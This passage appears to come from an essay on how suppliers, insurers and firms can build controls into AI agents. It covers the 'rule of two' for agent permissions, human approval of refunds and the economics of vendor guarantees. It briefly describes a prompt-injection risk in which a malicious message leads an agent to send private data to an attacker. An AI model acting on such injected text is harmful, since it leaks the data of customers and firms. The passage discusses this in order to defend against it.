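The quickest way to shorten the lag at thousands of firms is to build controls into the product. A supplier can give each agent its own identity, record what it does and pause it before it makes a payment, and customers get these controls without having to coordinate internally. Suppliers and insurers have also started to connect their systems. Businesses that use Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini can link them to Cowbell's risk assessment, and Trout and colleagues expect that model suppliers will eventually send insurers data on how each customer runs its agents.

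The supplier doesn't know the customer's work. Makers of electric motors had the same problem in the 1920s. They could build a motor that was safe around flammable vapors, but someone at the plant had to know which rooms contained the vapors.

Under a safety rule called the "rule of two," an AI agent should be able to do at most two of three things: read input from people the firm has no reason to trust, see private data, and send information out or make important changes. If it can do all three, a malicious message could make it send private data to an attacker. The rule is easy to build in because software can count permissions.

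The refund agent needs all three, because it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and moves money. The supplier can flag this, but a blanket ban on the combination would make the product useless for refunds. The shop could split the job, so that one agent reads the message and fills in a fixed form, and another sees only the form and prepares the refund. It could also have a clerk approve each payment. The choice depends on the shop's volume, staff and tolerance for delay, none of which the supplier knows.

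Suppliers also need a reason to bother. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* gives a simple condition for when a supplier gains by guaranteeing its agents' work. The guarantee has to raise the share of potential customers who sign up by at least

B / ACV

where B is its expected cost per customer and ACV is the average value of a contract. If a contract is worth $50,000 and the supplier expects to pay out $1,000 per customer, it needs an increase of 2 percentage points. A nervous buyer such as a bank could easily make up the difference. For a cheap tool that sells for $500 and carries the same risk, the guarantee could never pay.

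ElevenLabs advertises its certificate as a reason to use its agents for mission-critical work, so the control helps pay for itself, as the automatic coupler did. The same limitation applies, because suppliers will be slow to build controls that customers don't ask about.

A supplier could still make the customer do its part by designing the software so that a refund agent won't start until someone has set a refund cap, named an owner and chosen who reviews large payments. This would add perhaps an hour to setup, and rival products without these steps would look easier to use, so suppliers may need pressure from insurers or the law to require them. The software can check that an owner has been named, but only the firm can make sure that person has the authority to switch the agent off.
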